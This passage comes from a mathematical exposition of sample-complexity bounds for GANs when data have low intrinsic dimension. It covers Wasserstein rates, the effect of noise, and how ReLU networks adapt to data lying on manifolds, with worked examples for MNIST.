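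d_H(P_ĝ, μ) ≤ ε_opt + 2E + min over g of d_F(P_g, μ̂_n) + min{d_F(μ̂_n, μ), d_H(μ̂_n, μ)}.

Here ε_opt is the amount by which the trained objective exceeds its minimum. The sampling error appears only once because the generator term measures the distance to μ̂_n instead of μ. A detour through μ would bring back the second copy. (Estimating the average over the noise from m draws adds one more term, which depends on m.)

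In the bound of Schreuder and colleagues, n appears only in the sampling error. In the bound of Huang and colleagues, the empirical distribution μ̂_n also appears in the generator term, but a large enough generator makes that term zero for any n samples. More data then improves the bound only by reducing the sampling error.

Yang (2022), in *Learning Distributions by Generative Adversarial Networks*, compares this with regression, where a network learns a function from observations. Regression has one approximation error, while a GAN has two, one for each network. A larger regression network can fit more of the noise in the observations, so its statistical error tends to grow with its size. In the GAN bound, the statistical error is the last term, which is at most d_H(μ̂_n, μ), and this quantity doesn't depend on either network. Huang and colleagues conclude that, apart from the optimisation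 error, a GAN's error falls at least as fast as the empirical distribution's when the networks are large enough. The remaining question is how fast that is for low-dimensional data.

### Moving the test functions to a smaller cube

Schreuder and colleagues assume that each data point is X_i = g*(U_i), where U_i is uniform on the d-dimensional unit cube and g* is a fixed Lipschitz map, meaning that it stretches distances by at most a factor of L. For the face pictures described earlier, U_i would hold three numbers, two for the pose and one for the lighting.

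Take any test function f on images with slope at most 1, and define h(u) = f(g*(u)). This is a function on the small cube, and its slope is at most L. The average of f over the n images equals the average of h over U_1, ..., U_n, and the average of f under μ equals the average of h over the whole cube. Any gap that f shows between sample and truth in D dimensions is therefore the same gap that h shows in d dimensions. Taking the largest gap over all f gives

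W1(μ̂_n, μ) ≤ L · W1(Û_n, uniform distribution on the d-dimensional cube),

where Û_n is the empirical distribution of the U_i. The U_i appear only in the proof. Nobody needs to observe them, and training makes no use of them.

For d above 2, the expected distance on the right is at most a constant times √d·n^(−1/d). Together with the triangle inequality, this proves the theorem of Schreuder and colleagues:

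E W1(P_ĝ, μ) ≤ min over g of W1(P_g, μ) + c·L·√d·n^(−1/d),

where c is the same for all dimensions and distributions. For d = 1 the power of n is n^(−1/2), and for d = 2 it is n^(−1/2) log n. The ambient dimension can enter through L but not through the exponent. For example, if a single parameter runs from 0 to 1 and each of 784 pixels changes at a rate of up to 1, L can be as large as √784 = 28.

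Schreuder and colleagues remark on the "embarrassing simplicity" of the result, but say that, to their knowledge, nobody had pointed out the effect for generative models before. The theorem holds for any class of generators, because the class affects only the approximation error.

The main assumption is that g* exists and is Lipschitz. Schreuder and colleagues defend it by noting that the generators GANs learn are Lipschitz and produce good images. This makes the assumption plausible but does not give a value for L, to which the bound is proportional. The assumption also excludes data in separate pieces, as does every definition of dimension that uses a single smooth map. Huang and colleagues add that the theorem lets the discriminator use every function with slope at most 1, whereas a real discriminator is a network.

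The same argument works for smoother test functions. If f and all the coordinates of g* have bounded derivatives up to a whole-number order β, then by the chain rule so does h. The sampling error is then of order n^(−β/d) when β is below d/2 and n^(−1/2) when β is above d/2. Both f and g* have to be smooth. For example, f(x) = x has derivatives of every order, but h has a corner if g*(u) = |u − 1/2|. In this version of the theorem, the constant in front of the rate depends on D as well as d.

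### Counting occupied cells

The proof used the rate n^(−1/d) for uniform samples on the cube, which goes back to Dudley. Weed and Bach prove rates of this kind by moving mass in stages, from coarse to fine scales. Their proof shows where the exponent comes from and why the behaviour changes at d = 2.

We can divide the region that contains the data into cells about 1/3 wide, divide each of those into cells about 1/9 wide, and so on. To turn the empirical distribution into the true one, we first move mass between the largest cells until each holds the right total, then correct the totals of the smaller cells inside each large one, and continue downwards. At level k, the cells are about 3^(−k) wide and mass moves only within a cell one level up, so it travels a distance of order 3^(−k).

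The amount of mass to move depends on the number of cells. If a cell has probability p, the share of samples that fall in it typically differs from p by at most about √(p/n). Over N cells, these differences add up to at most about √(N/n), a value they reach when all cells are equally likely. A d-dimensional region has about 3^(kd) cells at level k, so the cost of that level is about

3^(−k) · √(3^(kd)/n) = 3^(k(d/2 − 1)) / √n.

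For d = 1, each level adds less to the bound than the one before, so the coarsest level dominates and the total is of order n^(−1/2). For d = 2, all levels add the same amount, and since there are about log n of them, the bound is n^(−1/2) log n. For d above 2, finer levels add more. We stop refining when there are as many cells as samples, at a cell width of n^(−1/d). The last level then adds about n^(−1/d), and so does moving the remaining mass within the smallest cells.

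This argument counts only the cells that contain data, so it does not involve D. It also does not need the map g*, so the data may lie in several pieces or on a set that crosses itself. A small share of the probability may even fall outside the counted cells, provided this share shrinks fast enough as the cells get smaller. The definition of the upper Wasserstein dimension specifies how fast it must shrink. Weed and Bach prove that for every s above this dimension, the expected W1 error of the empirical distribution is at most of order n^(−1/s). Dudley had already proved this for W1, and Weed and Bach extended it to Wasserstein distances of higher order, which penalise long moves more heavily.

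They also prove a lower bound using a lower Wasserstein dimension. This dimension is the exponent at which the number of balls needed to cover all but a share τ of the probability grows as their radius shrinks, in the limit as τ goes to 0. For every t below this dimension, the W1 error is at least of order n^(−1/t). The proof uses the earlier argument for the uniform distribution on the unit cube, so the bound holds for every distribution on n points, even when the points are chosen optimally. If μ has a density on a compact smooth manifold of dimension d, with d at least 2, the upper and lower dimensions both equal d. The error of the empirical distribution then shrinks as n^(−1/d), up to an arbitrarily small change in the exponent.

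### Counting test functions

Huang and colleagues reach the same rate by counting test functions instead of cells. For a single test function with values between −1 and 1, the average over n samples differs from the true average by about n^(−1/2). For the worst of N test functions, the error is about √(log N / n), because large errors are exponentially rare. A million functions therefore increase the error only by a factor of about four.

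A Hölder class contains infinitely many functions, so we replace it with a finite list that has a member within ε of every function in the class. The sampling error depends only on the values that test functions take where the data lie, so the list has to be accurate only on that set rather than on the whole D-dimensional cube.

To see how long the list must be, suppose β is at most 1 and cut this set into pieces of width ε^(1/β). A test function changes by at most ε within a piece, so one value per piece describes the function well enough. If the set has Minkowski dimension d, there are about ε^(−d/β) pieces. On a connected set, the value on one piece leaves only a few possibilities for the value on a neighboring piece, so the logarithm of the number of possible descriptions is of order ε^(−d/β). For β above 1, the description also records derivatives, but the result is the same. Andrey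 Kolmogorov and Vladimir Tikhomirov proved this estimate in 1961, with an extra factor of log(1/ε) for sets that are not connected.

A single list gives a sampling error of about ε + ε^(−d/(2β))/√n. The first term is the list's approximation error, and the second is the largest sampling error among the functions on the list. The two terms are equal when ε = n^(−β/(2β + d)), which gives a rate of n^(−1/16) for β = 1 and d = 14. The general rate has the same form as the early GAN rate of Chen and colleagues, with the intrinsic dimension d in place of the ambient dimension D, and it is slower than n^(−β/d).

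Using many lists of increasing accuracy removes the extra 2β. We describe each test function by a member of a short, coarse list plus a series of ever smaller corrections. The corrections at accuracy ε come from a long list, but each is only about ε in size, so the worst of them contributes about ε·√(log N(ε)/n), where N(ε) is the covering number of the test functions on the data set. Adding up the contributions leads to Dudley's entropy integral. Up to a constant factor, the sampling error is at most the smallest value, over all δ between 0 and 1/2, of

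δ + (1/√n) · ∫ from δ to 1/2 of √(log N(ε)) dε,

where δ is the accuracy at which the corrections stop. With log N(ε) of order ε^(−d/β), the integrand is of order ε^(−d/(2β)), and the result depends on how d compares with 2β:

- If d is below 2β, the integral stays finite as δ goes to 0, so the sampling error is of order n^(−1/2).
- If d equals 2β, the integral grows like log(1/δ), and δ = n^(−1/2) gives n^(−1/2) log n.
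- If d is above 2β, the integral grows like δ^(1 − d/(2β)). Choosing δ = n^(−β/d) makes both terms of order n^(−β/d).

For W1, β is 1, so the change again happens at d = 2. Allowing for sets that are not connected adds a factor of log n to the bound. Using this bound on the sampling error and suitably chosen networks, Huang and colleagues proved in 2022 that, for d above 2β, a GAN's error is at most the optimisation error plus a term of order n^(−β/d) log n. Unlike Schreuder and colleagues, they use a network as the discriminator and do not assume that a smooth map generates the data.

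These rates describe the average error over possible data sets, but the error for a particular data set is rarely much larger. Replacing one sample changes the sampling error by at most 2/n. From this, Huang and colleagues deduce that the sampling error exceeds its average by more than √(2 log(1/q)/n) with probability at most q. For 60,000 samples and q = 0.01, that margin is 0.012.

### The bound in upper Wasserstein dimension

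Chakraborty and Bartlett published a more general GAN bound in 2025. They assume that the data lie in the unit cube and that some true generator with a given smoothness turns the noise exactly into μ. Let s be any number above d*_β, the upper Wasserstein dimension of μ for test functions of smoothness β. Then with a suitably sized generator network and large enough n, the expected error satisfies

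E d_H(P_ĝ, μ) ≤ C·n^(−β/s).

The proof starts from the same triangle inequality as the proof by Schreuder and colleagues, and the sampling error is again the dominant term. Chakraborty and Bartlett bound it by extending Dudley's result from W1 to test functions of any smoothness β. They divide the space into nested cells and approximate each test function on each cell by a Taylor polynomial.

When the Minkowski dimension is at least 2β, the upper Wasserstein dimension never exceeds it. The new exponent is therefore at least as good as that of Huang and colleagues, except that s must be strictly greater than d*_β. This small loss in the exponent also absorbs the log n factor. For data with a density on a compact smooth manifold, the theorem gives essentially the rate of Dahal and colleagues, without requiring the density to be bounded.

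The distribution with 784 independent coordinates 1/k, from the comparison of definitions, shows how much the bound on the sampling error can improve. Its Minkowski dimension of 392 gives a W1 rate of about n^(−1/392), while its upper Wasserstein dimension of 2 allows every exponent below 1/2. But if the noise is uniform, the GAN theorem doesn't cover this distribution, because no continuous generator can produce its isolated points. A separate theorem by Chakraborty and Bartlett removes the assumption of a smooth true generator but requires a larger network. The faster rate also holds only once the sample is large enough, and the size needed may depend on μ. At ordinary scales this distribution has an effective dimension of at least 157, so no real data set would be large enough to benefit.

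Chakraborty and Bartlett caution that the constants in their theorems may grow exponentially with D. They also let the discriminator use the whole Hölder class and leave out the optimisation error. They prove an escape from the curse of dimensionality in their own sense of the phrase, which concerns only the exponent.

### The rate for MNIST

Schreuder and colleagues also cite an intrinsic dimension of about 14 for MNIST. The table shows what the W1 rate implies, ignoring constants, for this value and some others. The values 7, 26 and 43 are among Pope and colleagues' estimates for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

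| Dimension in the exponent | Error factor for n = 60,000 | Data needed to halve the error | Samples for an error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.21 | 128 times as much | 10^7 |
| 14 | 0.46 | 16,384 times as much | 10^14 |
| 26 | 0.65 | 7 × 10^7 times as much | 10^26 |
| 43 | 0.77 | 9 × 10^12 times as much | 10^43 |
| 784 | 0.99 | 10^236 times as much | 10^784 |

Replacing 784 by 14 greatly reduces the data needed. Halving the error now takes 2^14 times as many images, or about a billion if we start from MNIST's 60,000. But with 60,000 images the factor is still 0.46, and reducing it to 0.1 would take about 10^14 images, more than a billion times the size of MNIST. For 60,000 images to be enough, the dimension could be no higher than 4.8.

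If we cut each of 14 directions in half, we get 16,384 cells with three or four images in each on average, which is enough to resolve detail at that scale. If we cut each direction into thirds, we get 4.8 million cells, about 80 for every image, and the data set is too small to resolve them.

The omitted constants could change these numbers, but the constants in the available proofs don't improve them. When Weed and Bach scale distances so that no two points are more than 1 apart, their explicit constant for 14 dimensions is about 54, so their guarantee is weaker than the trivial bound of 1 until n exceeds 10^24. Their constant is probably far from the best possible, so a lower bound on the error in a simple case is a useful check.

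Suppose the data were uniform on a flat 14-dimensional cube of side 1. A ball of radius r in 14 dimensions has a volume of about 0.6·r^14, so 60,000 balls need a radius of at least 0.47 to match the cube's volume. Even if balls of that radius could fill the cube without overlapping, a random point would be on average 14/15 of the radius, or 0.44, from the nearest centre. The W1 error of any distribution on 60,000 points is therefore at least 0.44. Two random points in the cube are about 1.5 apart, so the sampling error is more than a quarter of the typical distance between data points.

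A large sampling error doesn't prove that the trained generator is equally far from μ, because the triangle inequality gives only an upper bound. But Chakraborty and Bartlett also show that over all distributions whose upper Wasserstein dimension is at most d, no method has a worst-case rate essentially better than n^(−1/d) in W1. Singh and Póczos inferred that image distributions must form a much smaller class than all distributions on the cube, and the same reasoning now applies to the class of 14-dimensional distributions. Low dimension alone therefore doesn't explain why GANs succeed with 60,000 images. Either the distributions have other helpful structure, such as smoothness, or a generator can produce convincing images while its W1 error is still large.

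## Data near a low-dimensional set instead of on it

Every photograph contains small random errors from the camera's sensor. These errors differ from pixel to pixel, so they almost always move the image off any low-dimensional set. If each pixel's error varies over even a tiny interval, independently of the others, the noisy images have a density on D-dimensional space. All the dimensions defined earlier then equal D, and the sampling error eventually falls no faster than n^(−1/D).

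The guarantees for low-dimensional data therefore don't cover real images directly. One way to extend them is to assume that only the clean images are low-dimensional and count the noise as an extra error. Another way is to measure dimension only at scales coarser than the noise, because a limited number of images can't reveal finer structure.

### Noise as an extra error

Huang and colleagues model an image as X = Y + ξ. The clean image Y lies on a set of Minkowski dimension d, and the noise ξ is independent of Y and has mean zero. The mean squared length of ξ, written V, is the sum of the noise variances of all D pixels.

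Moving every noisy image back to its clean version takes an average distance of at most √V. In W1, the noisy distribution μ is therefore within √V of the clean distribution, and the noisy sample is on average within √V of the corresponding clean sample. To get from μ to the noisy sample, we can go by way of the clean distribution and the clean sample. This detour includes the noise twice and the low-dimensional sampling error once. For β = 1, d of at least 2 and suitably chosen networks, the GAN's expected error is then at most

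ε_opt + 2√V + C·n^(−1/d)·log n,

where C does not depend on n. If the aim is to learn the clean distribution instead of μ, the first leg of the detour drops out and the noise term is only √V. For β above 1 the noise term in μ's bound is 2√(D·V), because test functions in those classes can have slopes of up to √D. Huang and colleagues point out that the bound is useful only if √V is negligible, and they suggest the noise variance as a measure of how well the assumption of low dimension holds.

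Dahal and colleagues also take the clean distribution as the target, but their noise term is 2√V. Their generator approximates the clean distribution instead of reproducing the sample, so their proof applies the triangle inequality through the noisy sample twice.

Schreuder and colleagues assume less about the noise. It may depend on the clean image and need not average to zero, as long as its average length is at most σ. A share ρ of the data may be outliers with arbitrary values. Replacing an image changes the value of a test function between −1 and 1 by at most 2, so the outliers change its average by at most 2ρ. The bound on the GAN's error therefore contains an extra term proportional to σ + 2ρ.

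This resolves the problem in the earlier example, where 1 per cent of random static raised every dimension to D. If we treat the static as outliers, it adds a fixed error and leaves the rate unchanged. The added error is larger in W1, whose test functions can take larger values. A picture in which every pixel is uniform between 0 and 1 is about 16 away from a typical MNIST digit, so 1 per cent of such pictures would add about 0.16.

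### The size of the noise term for MNIST

Suppose each MNIST pixel has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, which is barely visible. Then the total noise variance V is 784 × 0.01² = 0.0784, and √V is 0.28, which is close to the true distance between the noisy and clean distributions. If the clean images form a 14-dimensional set, the other 770 directions lead away from it, so a noisy image is typically about 0.01 × √770 ≈ 0.277 from the nearest clean one.

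The ambient dimension therefore appears again, but as a square root instead of in the exponent of n. Quadrupling the number of pixels would double the noise term, but it would also roughly double the distances between images, because each old pixel would become four similar ones. The noise would stay about the same relative to those distances.

To judge whether 0.28 is large, we can compare it with the distance between two digits. If they differ by the full step from black to white in 100 pixels, which is roughly typical of MNIST, they are √100 = 10 apart. The noise is then about 3 per cent of that distance. For 60,000 points on a flat 14-dimensional cube, the sampling error was more than a quarter of the typical distance between points. The same proportion here would give a sampling error of nearly 3, ten times the noise term. Noise of 0.1 per pixel would total 2.8, about as large as the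 sampling error.

### Limits on removing the noise

Schreuder and colleagues also proved that no method can avoid this kind of error if the target is the clean distribution. For σ up to 1/2 and a large enough sample, every method has a worst-case expected error of at least 0.1(σ + ρ).

The proof constructs pairs of cases that produce the same data. For the noise, suppose each image is a single pixel. In one case, every clean image has the value 0 and the noise always adds σ. In the other, every clean image has the value σ and there is no noise. The observed value is σ in both cases, so any method must give the same answer. The two clean distributions are σ apart, so that answer is wrong by at least σ/2 in at least one case.

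Suppose the clean values are uniform between 0 and 1 − ρ and the outliers are uniform between 1 − ρ and 1. Or suppose the clean values are uniform between ρ and 1 and the outliers are uniform between 0 and ρ. The combined data are uniform between 0 and 1 in both cases, but the means of the clean values differ by ρ.

The noise in this proof is a constant shift, like that of a camera that brightens every picture by the same amount. This shift does not average to zero, so the lower bound does not apply to the noise model of Huang and colleagues. If the noise is independent of the clean image and its distribution is known, deconvolution can in principle recover the clean distribution. But according to *Rates of convergence for nonparametric estimation of singular distributions* (Chae, 2022), the best possible rate is very slow, for example 1/log n, unless the noise is small. At that rate, halving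 the error means squaring the sample size, from 60,000 images to 3.6 billion. The noise term is therefore a strict limit when errors are systematic and, unless the noise is small, a practical limit when they are random.

### Dimension at a finite scale

There is no such limit if the target is the noisy distribution μ itself, because the empirical distribution converges to μ. The rate is n^(−1/D) in the long run, but Weed and Bach showed that it can be much faster at first.

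With distances scaled as before, so that no two points are more than 1 apart, suppose the data lie within a distance w of a set S, and for every r up to 1/27, at most (3r)^(−d) balls of diameter r cover S, with d above 2. Then

E W1(μ̂_n, μ) ≤ C·n^(−1/d) for all n up to (3w)^(−d),

where C is the same constant as before, about 54 for d = 14. To see why, take a covering of S by balls of diameter r, with r at least w, and widen each ball by w on every side. The widened balls have a diameter of at most 3r and cover the noisy data. At scales above 3w, the noisy data therefore need no more balls than the bound for S allows. In the proof of the rate n^(−1/d), the smallest cells are about n^(−1/d) wide. As long as that width is at least 3w, none of the cells are small enough for the noise to matter.

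Normal noise is unbounded, so Weed and Bach also prove a version for data that are concentrated near S. If the probability that a data point lies farther than r from S is at most exp(−r²/(2σ²)) for every r, the fast phase lasts until n is of order σ^(−d), up to a logarithmic factor.

Suppose data are spread over a three-dimensional cube of side 1, with noise of total length 0.01 in 97 further directions. Ignoring constants, the sampling error is 0.1 for 1,000 samples and 0.02 for 125,000. At about a million samples it reaches 0.01, the size of the noise, and then almost stops falling. Halving the error from there takes about 2^100 times as many samples, because the total dimension D is 100. Independent noise vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so even two samples that were at the same point before noise was added are about √2 × 0.01 apart. More samples fill in the cube but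 hardly ever include a second point with similar noise.

Dividing MNIST distances by 28, the diagonal of the 784-dimensional unit cube, turns the noise of 0.28 into w = 0.01. If the clean digits meet the covering condition with d = 14, the fast phase lasts until n reaches 0.03^(−14), or about 2 × 10^21. It would still cover the actual 60,000 images with w as large as 0.15, so pixel noise of 0.28 would not stop MNIST from behaving like a 14-dimensional data set.

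The theorem shows how the fast phase arises, but it gives no practical number for MNIST. With a constant of 54, the guarantee is useless until n exceeds 10^24, and the fast phase is over by then. The real data may also vary more in the remaining directions than camera noise would suggest. Facco and colleagues' estimate of the dimension of the handwritten 2s already rose as the sample grew from 500 to 1,032 images, which they attributed to noise. If they are right, this variation must be far larger than 0.01 per pixel, and the fast phase could end before n reaches the size of MNIST.

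The constants are much better for data that form tight clusters. If m balls of radius w contain all the data, Weed and Bach's bound for n samples is 12√(m/n) in any ambient dimension, as long as n is at most m/(2w)². For ten clusters of radius 0.005, the bound holds for up to 100,000 samples and is about 0.15 at 60,000.

For general distributions, Weed and Bach define a dimension d_n that depends on the sample size n. Each scale r gives two numbers. The first is log n/log(1/r). The second is the largest value of log N/log(1/r') over all scales r' between r and 1/9, where N is the number of balls of diameter r' needed to cover all but a share r of the probability. The dimension d_n is the smallest value, over all r, of the larger of these two numbers. When d_n is above 2, the sampling error is at most a constant times n^(−1/d_n), and the constant does not grow with the dimension. Weed and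 Bach constructed distributions for which this bound is tight for every n, so the rate can slow down many times as finer structure appears. Singh and Póczos extended such bounds to unbounded data, which include data with normal noise.

Recent work by Genans and Wintenberger defines dimension at finite scales, using the W1 error over a range of sample sizes. Their guarantee for estimating this dimension requires a very wide range. For example, if d is 14 and their upper bound on the W1 error is twice their lower bound, the larger sample must be more than 2^28 (about 270 million) times the size of the smaller to guarantee an estimate within a factor of two of the true dimension. In their experiments, a ratio of 1.5 was enough to recover a dimension of 10, but this method cannot confirm a data set's dimension with certainty.

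*Intrinsic-Dimensional Wasserstein Guarantees for Private Synthetic Measures* (He, 2026) studies a different problem, how to release artificial data that protect the privacy of each person in a data set. When the privacy parameter is 1, the theorem assumes that at most A·r^(−d) balls of radius r cover the n data points, but only for r between (A/n)^(1/d) and 1. The W1 distance between the real and artificial data is then of order n^(−1/d), up to logarithmic factors. For A = 1, d = 14 and n = 60,000, the smallest radius in this range is 0.46, so the theorem places no condition on the data's structure at smaller scales.

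### Adding noise on purpose

Some methods, such as diffusion models, deliberately add noise to clean data. One reason is that maximum likelihood, which chooses the generator under which the observed data are most probable, requires a density, and a generator's output may not have one. The model in *Minimax optimal density estimation using a shallow generative model* (2023) is therefore the generator's output plus normal noise, and fitting it determines both the generator and the amount of noise.

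When the data lie very close to a thin set, adding noise only to the model may not be enough. In the comparison of distances, the two parallel line segments were 0.01 apart. If the model's segment has normal noise with standard deviation s, this gap lowers the log density of each data point by 0.01²/(2s²), which is 0.5 for s = 0.01 but 5,000 for s = 0.0001. Tiny misalignments can therefore dominate the likelihood, and Chae notes that likelihood methods can fail to find the clean distribution however large the sample grows. The remedy is to add artificial normal noise to the data as well, fit the model to the perturbed data, and then use the fitted generator without noise.

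Chae and co-authors had earlier derived a rate for this procedure. They assume that a true generator of smoothness α produces the clean data and consists of simpler functions, each of at most t variables. The observed data also contain a little normal noise with standard deviation σ in each coordinate. Up to logarithmic factors and constants, the W1 distance to the clean distribution is at most

n^(−α/(2(α + t))) + σ.

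Neither the ambient dimension D nor the latent dimension l appears in the exponent. The constant in front of σ can still depend on D, because the noise vector has length about σ√D.

A GAN compares averages of test functions instead of densities, so it doesn't need the artificial noise. Chae proved that a GAN-type estimator reaches the faster rate n^(−α/(2α + t)) + σ. For α = 2, t = 14 and n = 60,000, the first term is 0.29, compared with 0.50 for maximum likelihood on perturbed data. Chae also showed that no method has a better worst-case rate than n^(−α/(2α + t − 2)), which is 0.25 in this example.

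Chae suggests that the comparison may explain why GANs often outperform likelihood methods in practice. The evidence for this is limited, partly because the rate for maximum likelihood is only an upper bound, although Chae argues from classical theory that the bound is unlikely to improve. The discriminator in the GAN proof is also not a neural network. Chae built its test functions from the class of generators to keep their number small, and no one could compute the resulting estimator in practice.

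## How neural networks adapt to low-dimensional inputs

Unlike Chae, Huang and colleagues use a neural network as the discriminator. Their GAN reaches the rate set by d as long as both networks are suitably chosen. The curse of dimensionality could return, because a network may have to be impossibly large to approximate every smooth function of 784 pixel values.

Theorists first studied this problem for regression, where the data are pairs (X_i, Y_i) and the number Y_i is f(X_i) plus noise. For example, X_i could be a picture of a face and Y_i a noisy measurement of how far the face is turned. The function f is unknown, and β now stands for its smoothness. Training looks for the network with the smallest average squared error on the n pairs. A discriminator also assigns a number to each image, so much of the theory carries over to it. (A generator's input is noise with l coordinates, so its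 size depends on l instead.)

### The count on the whole cube

Most of the results concern ReLU networks. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant and applies the function ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which replaces negative numbers with 0. These networks can only compute functions made of linear pieces, so they need many short pieces to approximate a curve.

Yarotsky (2016), in *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks*, gave an efficient construction for functions on the D-dimensional cube whose smoothness β is a whole number:

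1. Squaring. The function g(x) = 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − 1/2) + 2 ReLU(x − 1) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. Applying g to its own output doubles the number of these teeth each time. If g_s is the result of s applications, x − g_1(x)/4 − g_2(x)/16 − ... − g_m(x)/4^m differs from x² by at most 4^(−(m+1)).
2. Multiplication. Since xy = ((x + y)² − x² − y²)/2, a network that can square can also multiply.
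3. Bumps. Place a grid with spacing 1/N on the cube. Around each of the (N + 1)^D grid points, build a bump that equals 1 near the point and falls to 0 before the next one. Each bump is a product of D one-dimensional trapezoids, and together the bumps add up to 1 everywhere.
4. Taylor polynomials. At each grid point, take the Taylor polynomial of f of degree β − 1. For β = 2 this is the tangent plane. Multiply each polynomial by its bump and add up the results.

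A small network can approximate the squaring function accurately because each extra layer divides the error by four. According to *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026), 11 layers of at most five units are enough for an error of one in a million.

The network must be large because the grid has many points. Near its grid point, each polynomial has an error of order N^(−β), so an accuracy of ε requires N to be about ε^(−1/β). The grid then has about N^D, or ε^(−D/β), points, and each requires a separate small subnetwork with about log(1/ε) weights.

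Yarotsky also proved that the exponent D/β is hard to improve. If the weights must vary continuously with f, the network needs at least about ε^(−D/β) of them. Without that condition, the same lower bound holds up to logarithmic factors for networks whose depth grows no faster than a power of log(1/ε). The exponent still depends on D even when the network's layout is chosen separately for each function, since for some functions it is at least D/(9β).

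The following table gives ε^(−dimension/β), omitting constant and logarithmic factors. The dimensions 14 and 43 are the earlier estimates for MNIST and ImageNet.

| Smoothness β | Accuracy ε | Dimension 14 | Dimension 43 | Dimension 784 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 10^14 | 10^43 | 10^784 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 10^7 | 3 × 10^21 | 10^392 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 10^14 | 10^43 | 10^784 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 3,000 | 6 × 10^10 | 10^196 |

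If the intrinsic dimension can replace D in the exponent, an accuracy of 0.1 for β = 2 takes 10^7 weights, an ordinary size for a network, instead of 10^392. However, the test functions that define W1 have only β = 1, and approximating them to the same accuracy takes 10^14 weights even in 14 dimensions, far more than any GAN has. Low intrinsic dimension therefore makes the networks feasible only if the functions are also fairly smooth or the required accuracy is modest.

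### Keeping only the occupied cells

Suppose the inputs lie on the diagonal of a square divided into 100 by 100 cells. The diagonal passes through only 100 of the 10,000 cells. The pieces of the network that handle the other cells don't affect the output for any actual input, so we can delete them. In general, a set of Minkowski dimension d meets about h^(−d) cells of side h. With h = ε^(1/β), that leaves about ε^(−d/β) pieces.

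*Adaptive Approximation and Generalization of Deep Neural Network with Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Nakada and Imaizumi, 2019) turned this idea into a theorem. The main difficulty was combining the pieces. Each piece must fall off gradually at the edge of its cell, so neighbouring pieces overlap, and adding them all lets their errors accumulate. Nakada and Imaizumi sort the occupied cells into groups in which any two cells are at least one cell width apart. The pieces within a group don't overlap, so the network can add them safely. It then takes the largest of the group totals, which ReLU units can compute exactly because max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a).

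Taking the largest total works if we first add a constant to f to make it positive. At any input, the piece for the input's own cell is close to f. Pieces from neighbouring cells are either close to f or falling towards 0, so the maximum stays close to f. The number of groups depends on D but not on ε, so greater accuracy requires more weights but no more layers.

For every d above the Minkowski dimension of the data, the theorem guarantees a network with C·ε^(−d/β) weights whose error is at most ε on the set where the data lie. Away from that set, the network can be badly wrong. If no occupied cell is near an input, all the pieces are 0 there and the output does not depend on f. These errors do not matter in regression, where new inputs come from the same distribution as the training data, but a discriminator also has to score generated images, which may lie elsewhere.

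The ambient dimension also returns in the constant C. Nakada and Imaizumi describe its dependence on D as polynomial, but their bound on it includes a factor of D^d, or about 3 × 10^40 for MNIST. The factor arises because the error of a Taylor polynomial in D variables is a sum of about D^β terms. To keep the sum below ε, the cells have to be about D times narrower, so D^d times as many are occupied. With this factor, the guarantee for β = 2 and ε = 0.1 needs more than 10^47 weights. (The constant missing from the figure of 10^392 is far larger still.)

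### From network size to a regression rate

A larger network approximates f better but also fits more of the noise in the observations. With W weights, the squared approximation error is about W^(−2β/d) and the error due to noise is about W/n. The two are equal when W = n^(d/(2β + d)), and the mean squared error is then of order

n^(−2β/(2β + d)).

Nakada and Imaizumi proved this rate up to a factor of (log n)². They also showed that no method has a better worst-case rate over all input distributions of Minkowski dimension at most d. For β = 2, d = 14 and n = 60,000, the formula gives a mean squared error of 0.09, compared with 0.95 if we replace d with 784.

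An experiment tested the theory by training networks on points from a sphere of dimension 4, 16, 64 or 100 inside a 128-dimensional space. The training sets had 100 to 1,000 points, and each run was repeated 100 times. As the theory predicts, the error was smaller for spheres of lower dimension, and it fell faster for the 4- and 16-dimensional spheres than for the other two as the training set grew.

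Their experiment on MNIST is weaker evidence. They added random noise in 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 directions to training sets of n = 100 to 500 digits and estimated the exponent of n in the test error. The exponent was −0.20 without noise, −0.17 with 50 noisy directions, −0.18 with 75 and −0.16 with 100. These differences are small, and each value rests on eight runs, because they ran ten and discarded the two with the largest errors.

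If the noise had made the data 100-dimensional, the formula for β = 2 would give an exponent of at most 0.04 in magnitude. The noise was probably too small to do this. Its variance was 0.01 in each of 100 directions, so its total length was about 1, while two digits are typically about 10 apart. A few hundred images are too few to reveal structure that fine, so the data remained low-dimensional at the scale they could reveal.

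### Charts instead of cells

For data on a manifold, a different construction avoids the factor of D^d. It treats f as a composition of two simpler steps, finding the d local coordinates of an input and computing f from them. Schmidt-Hieber (2019), in *Deep ReLU network approximation of functions on a manifold*, argued that this suits deep networks because the first layers can compute the coordinates and the later layers can compute a function of only d variables.

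Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Nonparametric Regression on Low-Dimensional Manifolds using Deep ReLU Networks*, a group that overlaps with the one behind the early GAN rate, worked out such a network in detail. They cover the manifold with balls whose radius is less than half its reach, so that the part inside each ball is nearly flat. The network has three parts:

- One part finds which balls contain the input by computing its squared distance from each centre and passing the result through an approximate step function.
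- Another projects the input onto the tangent plane at each centre, which gives d coordinates, and evaluates Taylor polynomials in those coordinates.
- The last part multiplies each polynomial by the output of the step function for the same ball and adds up the products.

The surface of a globe shows why the first part is necessary. If we project it onto the plane of the equator, every point in the northern hemisphere lands on the same spot as a point in the southern hemisphere. The two coordinates determine the input only if we also know its hemisphere.

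The network has about

ε^(−d/β) log(1/ε) + D log(1/ε) + D log D

weights and about log(1/ε) + log D layers. The ambient dimension only adds to the count, because it enters when the network reads the D coordinates to compute projections and distances. After that, all the polynomials have d variables. For MNIST, D log D is about 5,000, which is negligible next to 10^7. The regression rate is the same as before, apart from an extra logarithmic factor, and the constant in front of it depends on D only through log D and the geometry of the manifold.

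The number of balls is proportional to the surface area of the manifold divided by the radius to the power d, so halving the reach of a 14-dimensional manifold can multiply the number by 2^14, or 16,384. The theorem for manifolds does not apply to the white bar that slides across a black row, from the discussion of scale. Each time the bar has moved by a whole pixel, a new pair of pixels starts to change, so the images form a path with a right-angled corner at every step, and its reach is zero. The theorem for Minkowski dimension does apply to that path.

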